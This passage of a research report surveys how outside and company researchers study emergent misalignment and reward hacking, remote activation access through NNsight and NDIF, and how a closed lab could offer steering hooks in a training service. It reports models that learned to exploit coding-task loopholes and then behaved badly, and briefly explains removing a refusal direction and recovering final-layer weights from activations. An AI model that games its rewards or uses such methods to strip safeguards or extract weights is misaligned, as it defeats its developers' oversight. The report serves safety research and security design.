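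*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) later found that mixing in ordinary data doesn't reliably make a test more realistic. The team trained 61 models, each with about a billion parameters, to have one of three harmless quirks. The models believed false facts about baking cakes, favoured Italian food, or brought up submarines when the conversation turned to the military. The team used seven training methods and adjusted them until a given quirk appeared about equally often whichever method was used, so that differences in readability wouldn't just reflect how strong the behaviour was. Another 96 models learned a quirk by imitating the answers of a model that had it.

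In the most realistic of the seven methods, the team mixed the quirk into the preference data for OLMo 2 and reran the preference-training stage of its original training. This made the quirk one of many influences on the model, as an accidental flaw in a company's data would be. The table shows how often the quirk was correctly identified using activation oracles.

| How the model acquired its quirk | Average success of activation oracles |
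|---|---|
| Any of the seven training methods | 41.1% |
| The realistic method alone | 10.8% |
| Imitating a trained model | 16.3% |

With three other reading tools, the ranking of training methods varied between quirks and sometimes between OLMo and Gemma. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference. Adding an equal amount of ordinary data substantially lowered the oracles' success in two of eight comparisons, substantially raised it in two, and left it about the same in four.

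The two studies may disagree about mixing because Szablewski and colleagues held the strength of the behaviour constant. In the earlier study, mixing sometimes also weakened the behaviour, which could have made it harder to read. That study also tested mixing only on false facts learned from documents. The newer study is limited too, since it used only small models and harmless quirks.

**Realistic test cases can come from open models.** Szablewski and colleagues could build theirs because OLMo's training data were public. But their results mean that a method's success on one altered model is weak evidence that it will work on another, even when both behave the same way. A good test of preventative steering or ablation would therefore use several versions of the same trait, including one mixed into a full post-training stage.

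### What OpenAI learned from GPT-4o's activations

Two studies by company researchers show what access to a closed model can add. The first, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), looked for the cause of emergent misalignment inside OpenAI's GPT-4o.

They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on activations from the middle layer of the base model, using 136 billion tokens of text similar to the model's pretraining data. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on wrong answers in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. On 44 test prompts, they compared each feature's average strength before and after fine-tuning and picked the 1,000 features whose average had risen most. They then steered the model with each of these and kept the ten that affected misalignment most.

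The most influential feature was most active on text in which morally questionable characters spoke, so the team named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations suppressed their bad behaviour. The feature's activation also rose more in every misaligned model in the comparison than in any aligned one.

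The feature also gave an early warning. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad examples, and the feature became noticeably more active when only 5% were bad, even though the model gave no misaligned answers on the main test. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. An outsider could have uploaded the same mixtures to OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but at 5% would have seen a score of zero and had no way to detect the feature's increased activity.

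Outsiders also lacked the versions of GPT-4o and o3-mini that OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not safe. OpenAI compared these with the normal models and found that safety training made little difference to emergent misalignment in supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the models without safety training became more misaligned than the normal ones.

Researchers didn't need access to GPT-4o to arrive at the general idea that a few internal directions control emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues cite outside researchers who reached compatible conclusions with small open models at about the same time. Open models have since become more capable than GPT-4o, so an outsider with enough computing power could now repeat the whole analysis on a stronger model. In 2025, however, only OpenAI could show that the explanation held for a model it was selling to the public.

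Even OpenAI's study leaves the main question about training methods open. Wang and colleagues steered finished models, so they didn't test whether adding the toxic persona direction during fine-tuning would have kept GPT-4o from becoming misaligned. Their fine-tuning was also short and narrow, and they say a realistic post-training process might need different tools.

### Anthropic's production training

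In the second study, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested whether reward hacking in a company's real training could make a model misaligned more generally. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes the experiment. Anthropic gave its models information about possible hacks, either in a prompt or through synthetic documents, and then trained them on coding tasks from its own production reinforcement learning. Models that learned to hack those tasks also behaved badly on unrelated tests.

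Golechha and colleagues work at the UK's AI Security Institute, which has evaluated Claude models before their release. But they didn't have Claude's weights, Anthropic's reinforcement learning tasks or the details of its post-training, and they call this a "blocker" for their work on how hacking leads to misalignment. They rebuilt the experiment with two Olmo 3 models and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, ranging from 7 to 120 billion parameters. For the new tasks, they used competitive programming problems with three deliberate loopholes.

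When a prompt described the hacks, all four models learned to use them in most settings tried, even though the prompt asked them not to. When the information about the hacks came instead from about 70,000 synthetic documents, both Olmo models learned to hack but neither GPT-OSS model did.

Misalignment was much less consistent. In the document-trained Olmo runs, the average misalignment rate over six tests ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. One test, Frame Colleague, accounted for most of the misalignment, with a rate of 65% in the worst run. Training on the documents also made two of the four models more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, which MacDiarmid and colleagues hadn't seen at Anthropic.

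An outsider could not have found that Anthropic's own tasks can make its models misaligned. The open-model version instead tests how widely the effect holds. When the two results differ, the cause could be the models, the tasks or the earlier training. Running Anthropic's tasks on Olmo, or the institute's tasks on Claude, would help separate these explanations, but either experiment would require Anthropic's cooperation.

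### Which questions need a closed model

Researchers can use open-weight models to study how a method works and when it tends to fail, but not to find out what happened in a particular company's training.

| Question | What researchers need |
|---|---|
| How does steering or ablation change what the weights learn? | A small open-weight model |
| Does the method still work at around a trillion parameters? | A large open-weight model and enough chips |
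| Does it work when the bad examples are spread through a full post-training stage? | A fully open model such as Olmo, at up to 32 billion parameters |
| Do a company's own data or reinforcement learning tasks teach an unwanted trait? | That company's data or tasks, and ideally its model |
| Would the method have kept a trait out of a particular closed model? | An earlier checkpoint of that model, the later training data, and the ability to change activations during training |
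| Does the method work on a model more capable than any open one? | A closed frontier model, or a wait of some months |

For general research, it is often acceptable to wait for open models to catch up. If a method might fail only in models as capable as Claude Fable 5.2, outsiders can test it once an open model reaches that level, provided companies keep releasing open models. But a company deciding whether to release its newest model needs the answer sooner, because people may have been using that model for months by the time an open one matches it.

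## How do NNsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric run researchers' code on remote models?

Remote execution can let researchers study a large open-weight model without paying for the chips it needs. They send their code to a copy of the model that someone else is running and get back only the results. NNsight, a free Python library, packages the code, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a publicly funded service, runs it on the machines that hold the model.

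Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) introduced the two systems in *NNsight and NDIF* because researchers were mostly studying models much weaker than the best open ones. They examined 184 papers on the internals of open-weight models. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing scores about 25%. In 2024, the median newly released open model was about ten times as large as the median model that researchers studied, up from 2.7 times in 2019 and 2020.

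Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also cite Bucknall and Trager's call for a research API, though Bucknall and Trager left out NNsight's main operations, reading and changing internals.

### One request from start to finish

The code below reads the output of one layer in Llama-3.1-8B, adds a persona vector to it and gets the most likely next token. It follows the current NNsight documentation, for version 0.8.4 (November 2026).

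```python
import torch
from nnsight import TransformersModel

# NNsight reads the researcher's key from the environment variable NDIF_API_KEY
model = TransformersModel("meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B")
v = torch.load("evil_vector.pt")   # 4,096 numbers, prepared earlier
n = 15                             # the 16th of 32 layers

with model.trace("My neighbour asked for help, so I", remote=True):
    h = model.model.layers[n].output
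    before = h.clone().save()      # read the layer
    h[:] = h + 2 * v.to(h)         # add the vector
    token = model.output.logits[0, -1].argmax(-1).save()

print(model.tokenizer.decode(token))
```

This is ordinary steering of a finished model, with a strength of 2. A researcher with enough memory could remove `remote=True`, load the weights and run the same trace locally. With it, the request goes through these stages:

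1. Creating the model object loads a description of the model's layers but not its weights, which would take up about 16 gigabytes.
2. When Python reaches the `with` block, NNsight copies the code inside it and skips the block without running it.
3. NNsight packs the code together with the prompt and the vector, compresses the package and sends it to NDIF with the researcher's key.
4. The server checks the key and puts the request in the queue for that model. The researcher sees the status change from received to queued, dispatched, running and completed.
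5. The server starts a forward pass and runs the researcher's code beside it. At the first line of the block, that code waits until the 16th layer has finished. A hook then supplies the layer's output, and the forward pass pauses while the code copies the activations and adds the vector. When the code asks for the model's final output, the forward pass continues from the changed activations.
6. The server returns `before` and `token`, the two values marked with `.save()`, and discards the rest. On the researcher's computer they become ordinary variables.

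Saving only what the researcher needs keeps the download small. At two bytes per number, one layer's activations take about 8 kilobytes per token, while the predicted token is a single number. The example copies the activations before saving them because `before` would otherwise refer to the same numbers that the next line changes, and the researcher would get back the steered activations.

Some habits from ordinary Python cause errors in a trace. The NNsight guide for AI agents warns that code must access layers in the order the model runs them. If it accesses layer 5 and then layer 2, layer 2 has already run and its value can no longer be read. Another common mistake is to create a list outside the trace block and append results to it inside. The server appends to its own copy, so the local list stays empty. The code has to create and save the list inside the block.

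Researchers can catch some mistakes before joining a queue by scanning the code, which runs it on stand-ins that have the right shapes but no real values. They can also group several traces into a session, which goes to the server as one request and waits in the queue once. Later traces can use activations from earlier ones without downloading them. In one of the guide's examples, a session records an activation from a prompt about the footballer Megan Rapinoe, then inserts it into a prompt about the basketball player Shaquille O'Neal to see whether the predicted sport changes.

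### The intervention graph and its replacement

The original version of NNsight converted Python code into an intervention graph and sent the graph instead of the code. An intervention graph is a list of operations with links showing which values each one needs.

PyTorch treats a model as a graph, in which values such as activations feed into operations such as layers. An intervention adds the researcher's own operations to this graph and connects them to the model with getters and setters. A getter carries a value from the model to an added operation, and a setter carries the result back into the model. In the steering example, a getter would read the 16th layer's output, an added operation would compute h + 2v, and a setter would pass the result to the 17th layer.

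The combined graph can't contain a loop. A researcher can read layer 5 and write to layer 20, but can't read layer 20 and write the result to layer 5 in the same forward pass, because layer 20's output depends on layer 5's. Writing from layer 20 to layer 5 takes two passes, one to save the value and one to write it.

To build the graph, NNsight replaced each activation in the researcher's code with a stand-in called a proxy. When the code added two proxies, NNsight recorded the addition for the server to carry out later. NNsight then wrote the finished graph in JSON, a common text format, and sent it to NDIF.

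In an example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, the graph sets three neurons in Llama-3.1-8B to 10. Given the prompt "The truth is the", the changed model continues with "lie". The graph needs only a few operations, and another group could use the same text file to repeat the experiment exactly.

Current versions send the researcher's code instead of a graph. According to the NNsight guide, this code runs directly on real activations. An ordinary `if` statement can therefore depend on an activation's value, which wasn't possible with a proxy because it had no value yet. The project's older web page still describes the graph.

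The format changed again in January 2026, when an update by Fiotto-Kaufman (2026) made NNsight send functions as source code instead of bytecode. Bytecode is the compiled form that Python produces before running a program. It varies between versions of Python, so a request from a computer with Python 3.10 could fail on a server with 3.11. With source code, the server does the compiling. The update also added a command that compares the researcher's software versions with the server's.

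**Sending code instead of a graph makes experiments easier to write but the server harder to protect.** With a graph, the server could refuse any operation that wasn't on a list of permitted ones. By contrast, Garçon, Anthropic's internal system for inspecting large models remotely, runs whatever code a researcher writes. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues therefore considered it unsafe for several Garçon users to share one copy of a model, so each user needs a separate copy. NNsight has now moved closer to Garçon's approach, so safe sharing depends more on what the server allows the code to do. NDIF's technical manual has a section on a whitelist of Python modules, which suggests that the server still restricts researchers' code.

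### How researchers share one model

NDIF keeps one copy of each model loaded and runs many people's requests on it. Each request may need the chips for only a fraction of a second. On an ordinary research cluster, each user instead reserves machines, loads a model onto them and leaves them idle between experiments.

In the version that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, the server handles one request at a time, with a separate forward pass for each. They planned to combine requests later, so that one forward pass could process prompts from several users while each user's code could access only that user's part of the batch.

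Sharing works only if nobody changes the model for everyone else, so NDIF prevents direct access to the weights. Researchers can still imitate a change to the weights by changing activations. If W is a weight matrix, x its input and BA the product of a LoRA adapter's two thin matrices, then

(W + BA)x = Wx + BAx

Adding the adapter's output to the layer's output therefore has the same effect as adding the adapter to the weights. The addition applies only to that researcher's request, so the next user gets the original model.

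Running researchers' code on large models is more complicated because the server has to split each layer across several chips. When the code accesses an activation, the server gathers the pieces from all the chips, runs the code on the complete activation, splits the result again and continues running the model. Researchers can therefore write the same code for a model on one chip and for Llama-3.1-405B, which needs many.

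Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested the queue with up to 100 simulated users, each requesting one layer's output from Llama-3.1-8B running on a single workstation chip. The median waiting time rose roughly in proportion to the number of users, as expected when users take turns, and waiting times became less predictable. The requests were very short, with prompts of a few dozen tokens at most, and a long request would delay everyone behind it.

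### Is it faster than hosting the model?

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with running NNsight on a machine with four H100 chips. The task was activation patching, which copies activations from one input into the model's processing of another. Each run used a batch of 32 examples. The table gives average times in seconds for models from Meta's OPT and Llama families.

| Model | Loading, own machine | Loading, NDIF | Patching, own machine | Patching, NDIF |
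|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| OPT-6.7B | 3.5 | 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| OPT-66B | 23.7 | 0.4 | 1.89 | 2.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.0 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 43.6 | 0.7 | 1.99 | 2.37 |

The patching itself was slower on NDIF at every model size, by 0.3 to 0.9 seconds per run across the eight OPT models tested. NDIF's advantage is that the model is already loaded. According to the paper's main text, NDIF has faster running times for models with 3 billion or more parameters, but the detailed measurements don't support this if running time means the patching alone.

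For a single experiment on OPT-66B, loading and patching together took about 26 seconds on the researcher's own machine and about 3 seconds on NDIF. But the researcher loads the model only once per session, and each later run is 0.85 seconds faster on their own machine, so the total times are equal after about 27 runs. With Llama-3.1-70B, this takes about 114 runs.

These comparisons assume that the researcher has four H100s available. For someone who doesn't, an extra second per run matters little. The comparisons also exclude queueing time, which could easily exceed the differences in the table when the service is busy.

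NNsight itself adds little delay. On the same local machine, it patched Llama-3.1-8B in 0.34 seconds, while three other tools (baukit, pyvene and TransformerLens) took between 0.33 and 0.35 seconds. TransformerLens took about three times as long as the others to load a model, probably because it converts the weights to a standard format.

The team also compared NDIF with Petals, a system in which volunteers each host some of a model's layers. The two were about equally fast at ordinary text prediction, but NDIF was much faster at patching. Petals can't run a researcher's changes on its servers, so it has to send the activations to the researcher's computer and receive the changed ones back. NDIF makes the changes on the servers running the model and can return just the final measurement.

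All these tests predate the switch from graphs to code. NDIF's *Releases* (2026) reports general speed improvements since then, and support for vLLM, a program that runs language models quickly across several chips. Current figures are therefore likely to differ, although a remote request will always take some time for communication.

### The service in 2026

Northeastern University develops NDIF with the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. The US National Science Foundation funds NDIF. The models run on NCSA's Delta cluster. Its chips include Nvidia's H200, which is designed for large AI models, and the older and smaller A40.

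The service is free. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, education and research users can open an account if they have a US affiliation or a US collaborator. *Remote Execution*, a guide to a separate probing tool called lmprobe, describes access as limited to users based in the United States, but NDIF's own rule lets researchers abroad qualify through a collaborator. That rule still excludes many of the people who would benefit most, including independent researchers outside the US who have no US collaborator.

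Anyone in the world can run NNsight on their own machines. The code for NDIF's servers is also public, so another university or country could set up a similar service. People who don't write code can run experiments in a browser on NDIF's Workbench website.

The models NDIF hosts change, and NDIF's *nnsight* directs users to a status page that lists them. A third-party guide, Orchestra Research's *nnsight*, lists Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and models from the DeepSeek-R1 family. Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, well before the strongest open models of late 2026. The guide is undated, so researchers who need a newer model can check the status page.

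How much researchers use the service is less clear. NDIF asks them to email the team when they publish work based on the service, partly to track its impact. The test with 100 simulated users shows how the queue behaves under load but does not measure the number of real users.

### Do gradients and training work remotely?

The sources conflict on whether NDIF supports backward passes, which the training methods in earlier sections need. Reading and steering activations require only a forward pass.

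NNsight can compute gradients locally. Its current documentation includes an example that runs a backward pass and saves the gradient at one layer, without setting `remote=True`.

The project has advertised the same ability for remote models. On their web page, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues list access to activations, gradients and parameters, and promise a "seamless transition" between local and remote use. *NDIF resilient ecosystem*, another description of the project, also lists fine-tuning. But Orchestra Research states that gradients aren't supported for remote execution or for models running on vLLM.

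The original paper has the most specific evidence, in the form of three code examples written for remote use. One saves gradients from several parts of a model. Another trains a linear probe to predict layer 2's output in Llama-3.1-405B from layer 1's. The last trains a small LoRA adapter on Llama-3.1-70B:

1. The researcher opens a remote session, and the server creates the adapter's two thin matrices beside the model.
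2. For each batch, a trace runs the prompts through the model and adds the adapter's output to the last feedforward block.
3. The trace computes the loss, here the error in predicting the word "Paris", and runs a backward pass.
4. An optimizer updates the adapter but leaves the model's own weights alone.
5. When the session ends, the researcher can download the trained adapter.

This example is only a sketch, since the code never defines the adapter size it uses and the paper reports no results from running it. It shows that the designers intended remote training to be possible, but not that anyone has trained a useful adapter this way.

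Orchestra Research's statement is also weak evidence about the present because its guide still describes proxies, which current versions have replaced, and uses older syntax in its gradient example. NDIF added a "Gradients Remotely" section to its technical manual in January 2026. Orchestra Research and NDIF could both be partly right if gradient support depends on how the server runs each model, since a model hosted on vLLM would lack gradients even if others had them.

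Remote gradients therefore seem more likely than not to work on NDIF for at least some models, but no published test confirms that they do in late 2026. Remote training is less certain, because it also requires the server to keep an adapter and an optimizer running over many steps. Before relying on either, researchers can test it with a small request to the model they want to use.

If sessions of this kind do work, researchers could probably use them for preventative steering. They would add the line h[:] = h + εv to each trace before computing the loss, and leave it out when testing the result. Concept-ablation fine-tuning would need a projection in the same place. Neither method requires changing the shared model's weights.

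The main difficulty would be how long training runs take. If users still take turns, even a run as short as Grant and colleagues' 15 minutes would delay everyone else by the time it takes to run hundreds of ordinary requests. A service built for training would need to give training jobs their own copy of the model or find a way to interleave them with shorter jobs.

### Limits as an example for closed models

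Researchers can use NDIF to read and steer a large model without holding its weights. This answers the practical objection that such access would require a copy of the model or an account on the company's machines. The researcher's code can run on the same server as the model, and only the chosen results have to leave that server.

NDIF is an inference service for open-weight models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that it gives no access to closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude. Anyone who doubts an NDIF result can download the same weights and repeat the experiment elsewhere, which wouldn't be possible with a closed model.

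Remote LoRA training also starts from finished weights, so even a successful session would be a new, small fine-tuning run chosen by the researcher. It wouldn't give the researcher access to the run that produced the model, with the developer's data, optimizer and reinforcement learning tasks. NDIF therefore provides no example of an outsider changing activations during a company's training run.

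Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say companies could adopt the approach while keeping their weights secret, and encourage them to do so. A closed lab would have to connect such a system to its training software and restrict what researchers can save, because NDIF lets users download any activation they request.

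## How could a closed lab offer these interventions in its training service?

A closed lab could build on the design of Tinker, a commercial service that lets customers write their own training loop while the model's weights stay on the server. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, launched Tinker in October 2025. The service doesn't expose activations, but it solves several problems a lab would face in offering access to them.

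### What Tinker exposes now

Where most fine-tuning services just take a file of examples, Tinker splits training into smaller steps that the customer's program controls. Thinking Machines' *One Year of Tinker* (2026) lists four functions:

- `sample` generates text from the current model.
- `forward_backward` runs a batch through the model and computes the gradients.
- `optim_step` uses the gradients to update the weights.
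- `save_state` stores a checkpoint.

Tinker customers train a LoRA adapter on an open-weight model with between 4 billion and 1 trillion parameters. Tinker also seems to have briefly offered a model whose weights weren't public. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported in *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026) that on 6 November 2026 Thinking Machines announced its own model, Inkling 2 Small, for training on Tinker and planned to release the weights the following week.

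Customers can choose a built-in loss or write their own. Thinking Machines' *Loss Functions* explains how a custom loss works without the customer's code ever reaching the server:

1. The server runs a forward pass and returns the log-probability of each token in the training text.
2. The customer's computer calculates the loss from these numbers, and the rate at which the loss changes with each one.
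3. The server receives the rates, multiplies each log-probability by its rate, adds up the results and runs a backward pass on the sum.

The chain rule guarantees the right gradient. If ℓᵢ is the log-probability of token i and θ stands for the weights being trained, then

dL/dθ = sum over tokens of (dL/dℓᵢ) × (dℓᵢ/dθ)

The customer supplies the derivative of the loss with respect to each log-probability, and the server computes the derivatives of the log-probabilities with respect to the weights. Suppose the loss is the sum of the squared log-probabilities, and two tokens have log-probabilities of −1 and −3. The customer's derivatives are then −2 and −6, so the server runs its backward pass on −2ℓ₁ − 6ℓ₂. The extra forward pass increases the computation by half, and a step can take up to three times as long.

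The customer's loss can use only log-probabilities. Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient* reference describes a setting for the kind of input a custom loss receives, which currently accepts only "logprobs". None of the functions in the reference returns an activation or accepts a hook. The reference says `forward_backward` returns gradients, but the guide to losses lists only log-probabilities and the total loss, so the gradients probably stay on the server.

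This is a modest limitation for Tinker's customers, because they can download their adapter, attach it to the public weights on another machine and read any activation there. A closed lab's customers couldn't do this, since the model's weights wouldn't be public. The lab would also have reason to keep adapters on its server, because the shape of an adapter's matrices reveals the width of the layers it fits.

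### What training adds to remote inference

NNsight already runs researchers' hooks on remote models, but a training service has to do more. No closed lab has published a design for a training service that offers these interventions, so the requirements here are inferences from Tinker's documentation and from how the methods work.

Each user needs an adapter and an optimizer state, which includes the running averages that the optimizer keeps for every trained weight. At the usual 16 bytes per trained weight, an adapter with 100 million weights needs 1.6 gigabytes. A hundred such users would need 160 gigabytes, compared with 2 terabytes for the shared weights of a trillion-parameter model. Tinker can save the optimizer state with a checkpoint and restore both. A researcher testing a defence could therefore train for 100 steps, save, and then continue twice from the same point, once with a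 steering vector and once without.

Hooks must be active in both the forward and the backward pass, and whenever the server recomputes discarded activations. Tinker's custom losses use two forward passes. If the steering vector were applied only in the second, the customer would calculate the rates from an unsteered model, and the update would be wrong. The hook should therefore be a setting on the whole request.

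Evaluation requires the hook to be off, since the question is what the weights have learned. With Tinker's functions, a service could attach hooks to `forward_backward` and leave them out of `sample`. In a hypothetical version of Tinker, preventative steering could look like this:

```python
# Hypothetical: Tinker has no "hooks" setting
steer = [{"layer": 20, "action": "add", "vector": "evil", "strength": 2.0}]

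for batch in data:
    client.forward_backward(batch, "cross_entropy", hooks=steer)
    client.optim_step(settings)

answers = client.sample(test_questions)   # no hook
```

Reinforcement learning needs more care, because a researcher may want the vector present only during the update. PPO, one of Tinker's built-in reinforcement learning losses, divides the probability the model now gives a token by the probability it had when the model wrote the text. In a rewarded answer, a token stops contributing to the gradient once that ratio passes 1.2. If a token had a probability of 0.4 without the vector and 0.6 with it, the ratio would be 1.5 before any training, so the token would contribute nothing. The researcher could avoid this by first running the finished text through the steered model and using those probabilities as the denominator. Tinker already lets customers supply these probabilities.

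### Submitted code or a fixed menu

The lab could run code that researchers submit, as NNsight and Anthropic's Garçon do. Garçon's users can attach functions, or hooks, to named points in a model, run forward or backward passes with them in place, and supply their own loss, according to a 2021 article on Transformer Circuits, Anthropic's interpretability research site. Garçon shows that a closed lab can combine remote hooks with gradients, though its users are employees the lab already trusts.

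Alternatively, the lab could write all the code itself and offer a fixed menu of operations:

- return an activation's projection onto a chosen direction;
- add a vector to the activations;
- project a set of directions out of the activations;
- run a probe and return its score.

A researcher would then send only text, numbers and the names of stored vectors. The second operation covers preventative steering, and the third covers the ablation step of concept-ablation fine-tuning.

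The menu could also work with Tinker's approach to custom losses. If the server returned projections as well as log-probabilities, the customer's computer could calculate how fast the loss changes with each projection and send back those rates too. For a loss of L + λ(h · v), the rate for the projection is λ. Gradients would flow through the probe without any activation leaving the server. Thinking Machines would only have to accept a second value in an existing setting, though it has announced no plan to do so.

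Before projecting activations onto a persona vector, a researcher has to compute the vector by averaging activations, which the four operations can't do. A fifth operation could compute the vector from two sets of responses and store it under a name, so the researcher could use it without seeing its numbers.

The table compares the two designs with Tinker as it stands. The last two columns are inferences from what each method does.

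| Method | Tinker alone | Fixed menu | Submitted code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation prompting, adding safe examples, token filtering | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Following a trait across checkpoints | No | Yes | Yes |
| Building a persona vector | No | With the fifth operation | Yes |
| Preventative steering | No | Yes | Yes |
| Concept-ablation fine-tuning | No | Yes, once the directions are known | Yes |
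| Probe score as a reward | Only with a probe on a separate model | Yes | Yes |
| Gradients through a probe | No | If losses can use projections | Yes |
| Inoculation adapters | No | With a second, frozen adapter | Yes |
| Projecting a direction out of the gradient | No | No | If the code can change gradients |
| Training a sparse autoencoder | No | No | Yes, with enough storage |

Tinker handles the first row because customers write the training text and set each token's weight in the loss. Customers also calculate the rewards, so they can use a probe on a separate model.

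A menu of operations would be enough for most of the experiments that have given clear results on small models. It would be little help to someone inventing a new method, who would have to wait for the lab to add an operation. The lab could add operations as demand appeared, as Thinking Machines has done with losses. Its guide describes three built-in losses, and its *LoRA Primer*, from a later version of the documentation, lists five.

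As a compromise, a lab could let researchers write their own combinations of approved operations and have the server reject everything else. NNsight's original intervention graph allowed this. The developers of *vLLM Lens*, a tool for reading activations at high speed, found the graph approach hard to debug, but a lab that worries about running strangers' code may accept that difficulty.

### How much data would leave the server

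If a full activation has 10,000 numbers at two bytes each, a million activations take up 20 gigabytes. A million could be enough to train a probe, but a sparse autoencoder often needs hundreds of millions. A projection is one number per token, so storing it in four bytes takes 5,000 times less space than storing the activation it came from.

| Data | Size | Transfer time at 1 gigabit per second |
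|---|---|---|
| 1 million activations | 20 GB | Under 3 minutes |
| 500 million activations | 10 TB | 22 hours |
| 1 million projections | 4 MB | Under a second |
| 500 million projections | 2 GB | 16 seconds |

Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes collecting 3 billion activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, to train a sparse autoencoder. The activations took up about 33 terabytes after compression, or 11 kilobytes each. Downloading them at the same connection speed would take three days. One projection per activation would take up 12 gigabytes.

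Monitoring can need far less data. Nghiem and colleagues' seven-trait monitor reads one token from each of 115 prompts, producing 805 projections, or about 3 kilobytes, per checkpoint. Data size is therefore no obstacle to steering, ablation or monitoring. Researchers who want a sparse autoencoder should train it on the lab's machines and leave the activations there.

### Would hooks slow the service down?

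A training service is cheap to run partly because it can process many customers' data together. Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* points out that customers who train only adapters can share one copy of the main model, so the server can combine their requests into one batch. Hooks could interfere with batching if each customer wanted a different change at a different layer. Sending activations to the customer's computer and back, as Petals does, would cause the longest delays.

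Both designs avoid the wait by making the change on the server, and the added computation is negligible. Inkling 2 Small uses 17 billion parameters for each token, so a forward pass takes roughly 34 billion operations per token. Projecting one direction out of a 10,000-number activation takes about 40,000 operations, less than 1/800,000 of that total.

The harder problem is applying the right change to the right tokens. Goodfire explains that fast inference software joins tokens from unrelated requests into one long list, splits long prompts into pieces and spreads each layer over several chips, so its engineers had to track which activation belonged to which text. They copied activations out through a separate process to avoid delaying the model, and reached 14,000 tokens per second on a machine with eight chips. Ten such machines could collect all 3 billion activations in six hours, compared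 with nearly a week for a simpler approach. The team later used the same software to steer the model as it reasoned.

Goodfire made the job easier by processing only finished text. Generating text one token at a time relies on pre-recorded sequences of chip instructions, which are awkward to combine with hooks. Supervised fine-tuning also works on finished text, so it should avoid that difficulty. Reinforcement learning should too, if the hook is off while the model generates text. Fixed operations are easier to batch than submitted code, because the server can keep a list of vectors and look up the right one for each token, whereas arbitrary code from 50 customers might have to run 50 times.

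### Would it make the weights easier to steal?

Redwood Research, which had early access to Tinker, thinks Tinker's design improves security. It guesses that about 90% of the frontier-company researchers who fine-tune models run their scripts on machines with access to the weights. These researchers could copy the weights, or run the model without leaving a record. With an interface like Tinker's, they would first have to break into the server, which Redwood considers much easier to defend.

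Hooks create more ways to attack the service. Submitted code would run beside the weights, so a flaw in the software that confines it could expose them. A fixed menu removes the submitted code but still adds features that can have bugs, such as returning one customer's activations to another. The effect on risk also depends on who would use the service. Any hook adds risk if the user is an outsider who now has no access, but moving an employee who can already open the weights to a menu reduces it. Redwood identifies research on model internals as the main work on frontier models that an interface like Tinker's can't support, so a lab could build the menu to support that research by its own staff and later open parts of it to outsiders.

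Some attacks don't involve hacking the model's server. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sets out seven categories of risk, following workshops with evaluators, AI companies and security specialists. Google supported the work, and RUSI, a British defence think tank, published it. One category is stolen credentials. In August 2025, attackers took access tokens from a chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce accounts, and used them to copy customer data. Another is access that stays open after a project ends. The paper acknowledges that some of its threats are hypothetical, but these two are familiar from ordinary computer security and have known remedies, such as accounts that expire.

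### What activations could give away

An attacker might not need to break in if the service returned enough information to rebuild part of the model. The last layer is the most exposed. To compare two possible next tokens, a and b, the model multiplies its final activation h by a list of weights for each:

log p(a) − log p(b) = h · (w_a − w_b)

Someone who has h and the two log-probabilities knows everything in this equation except the difference in weights. If h has 10,000 numbers, 10,000 suitably varied activations give enough equations to solve for that difference. Those activations would take up only 200 megabytes. Middle layers are harder to recover this way because their calculations aren't linear and depend on other tokens, but an attacker could train a copy to imitate them.

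Services already leak some of this information. Charnock and colleagues cite research showing that log-probabilities alone can reveal details such as a model's internal width. Hurel and colleagues note that OpenAI said DeepSeek may have trained models on OpenAI's outputs, which would have required only ordinary access. So a lab should ask how much a projection adds to what its customers can already learn.

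A few projections reveal little about an activation. A researcher who reads 20 directions learns 20 of the 10,000 numbers needed to describe it, but someone who could choose directions freely could request 10,000 and reconstruct the whole activation. A lab that offers projections would therefore need to limit the number of directions per project, count them across related accounts, and exclude the final layer. It could also round the results, since a monitor rarely needs full precision. These limits are inferred from the arithmetic, and nobody has published a test of how well they would stop a determined attacker.

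### Misuse of the trained models

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, and hooks could make this easier. A customer who wanted a model without refusals would normally need training data that taught it to comply. If a menu let the customer project out any direction, they could remove the refusal direction directly. They could just as easily add an evil vector while the model writes its answers.

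A lab could allow hooks only during training and check the resulting model before the customer could use it. The check wouldn't catch everything. Redwood Research warns of covert malicious fine-tuning, in which someone trains a model to behave badly without the provider noticing, and says it is unclear whether anyone can reliably prevent or detect it. Training services without hooks already have this problem.

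The same software would give the lab a new defence, because the lab could read a set of trait directions on every customer's adapter and inspect any adapter that moved sharply towards harm. It would have to make exceptions for safety research, since a team studying emergent misalignment needs to produce misaligned models. A harmful adapter would affect only the people who can load it, whereas Hurel and colleagues worry that an attacker who alters a model could affect all its later users.

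### How much work would it be?

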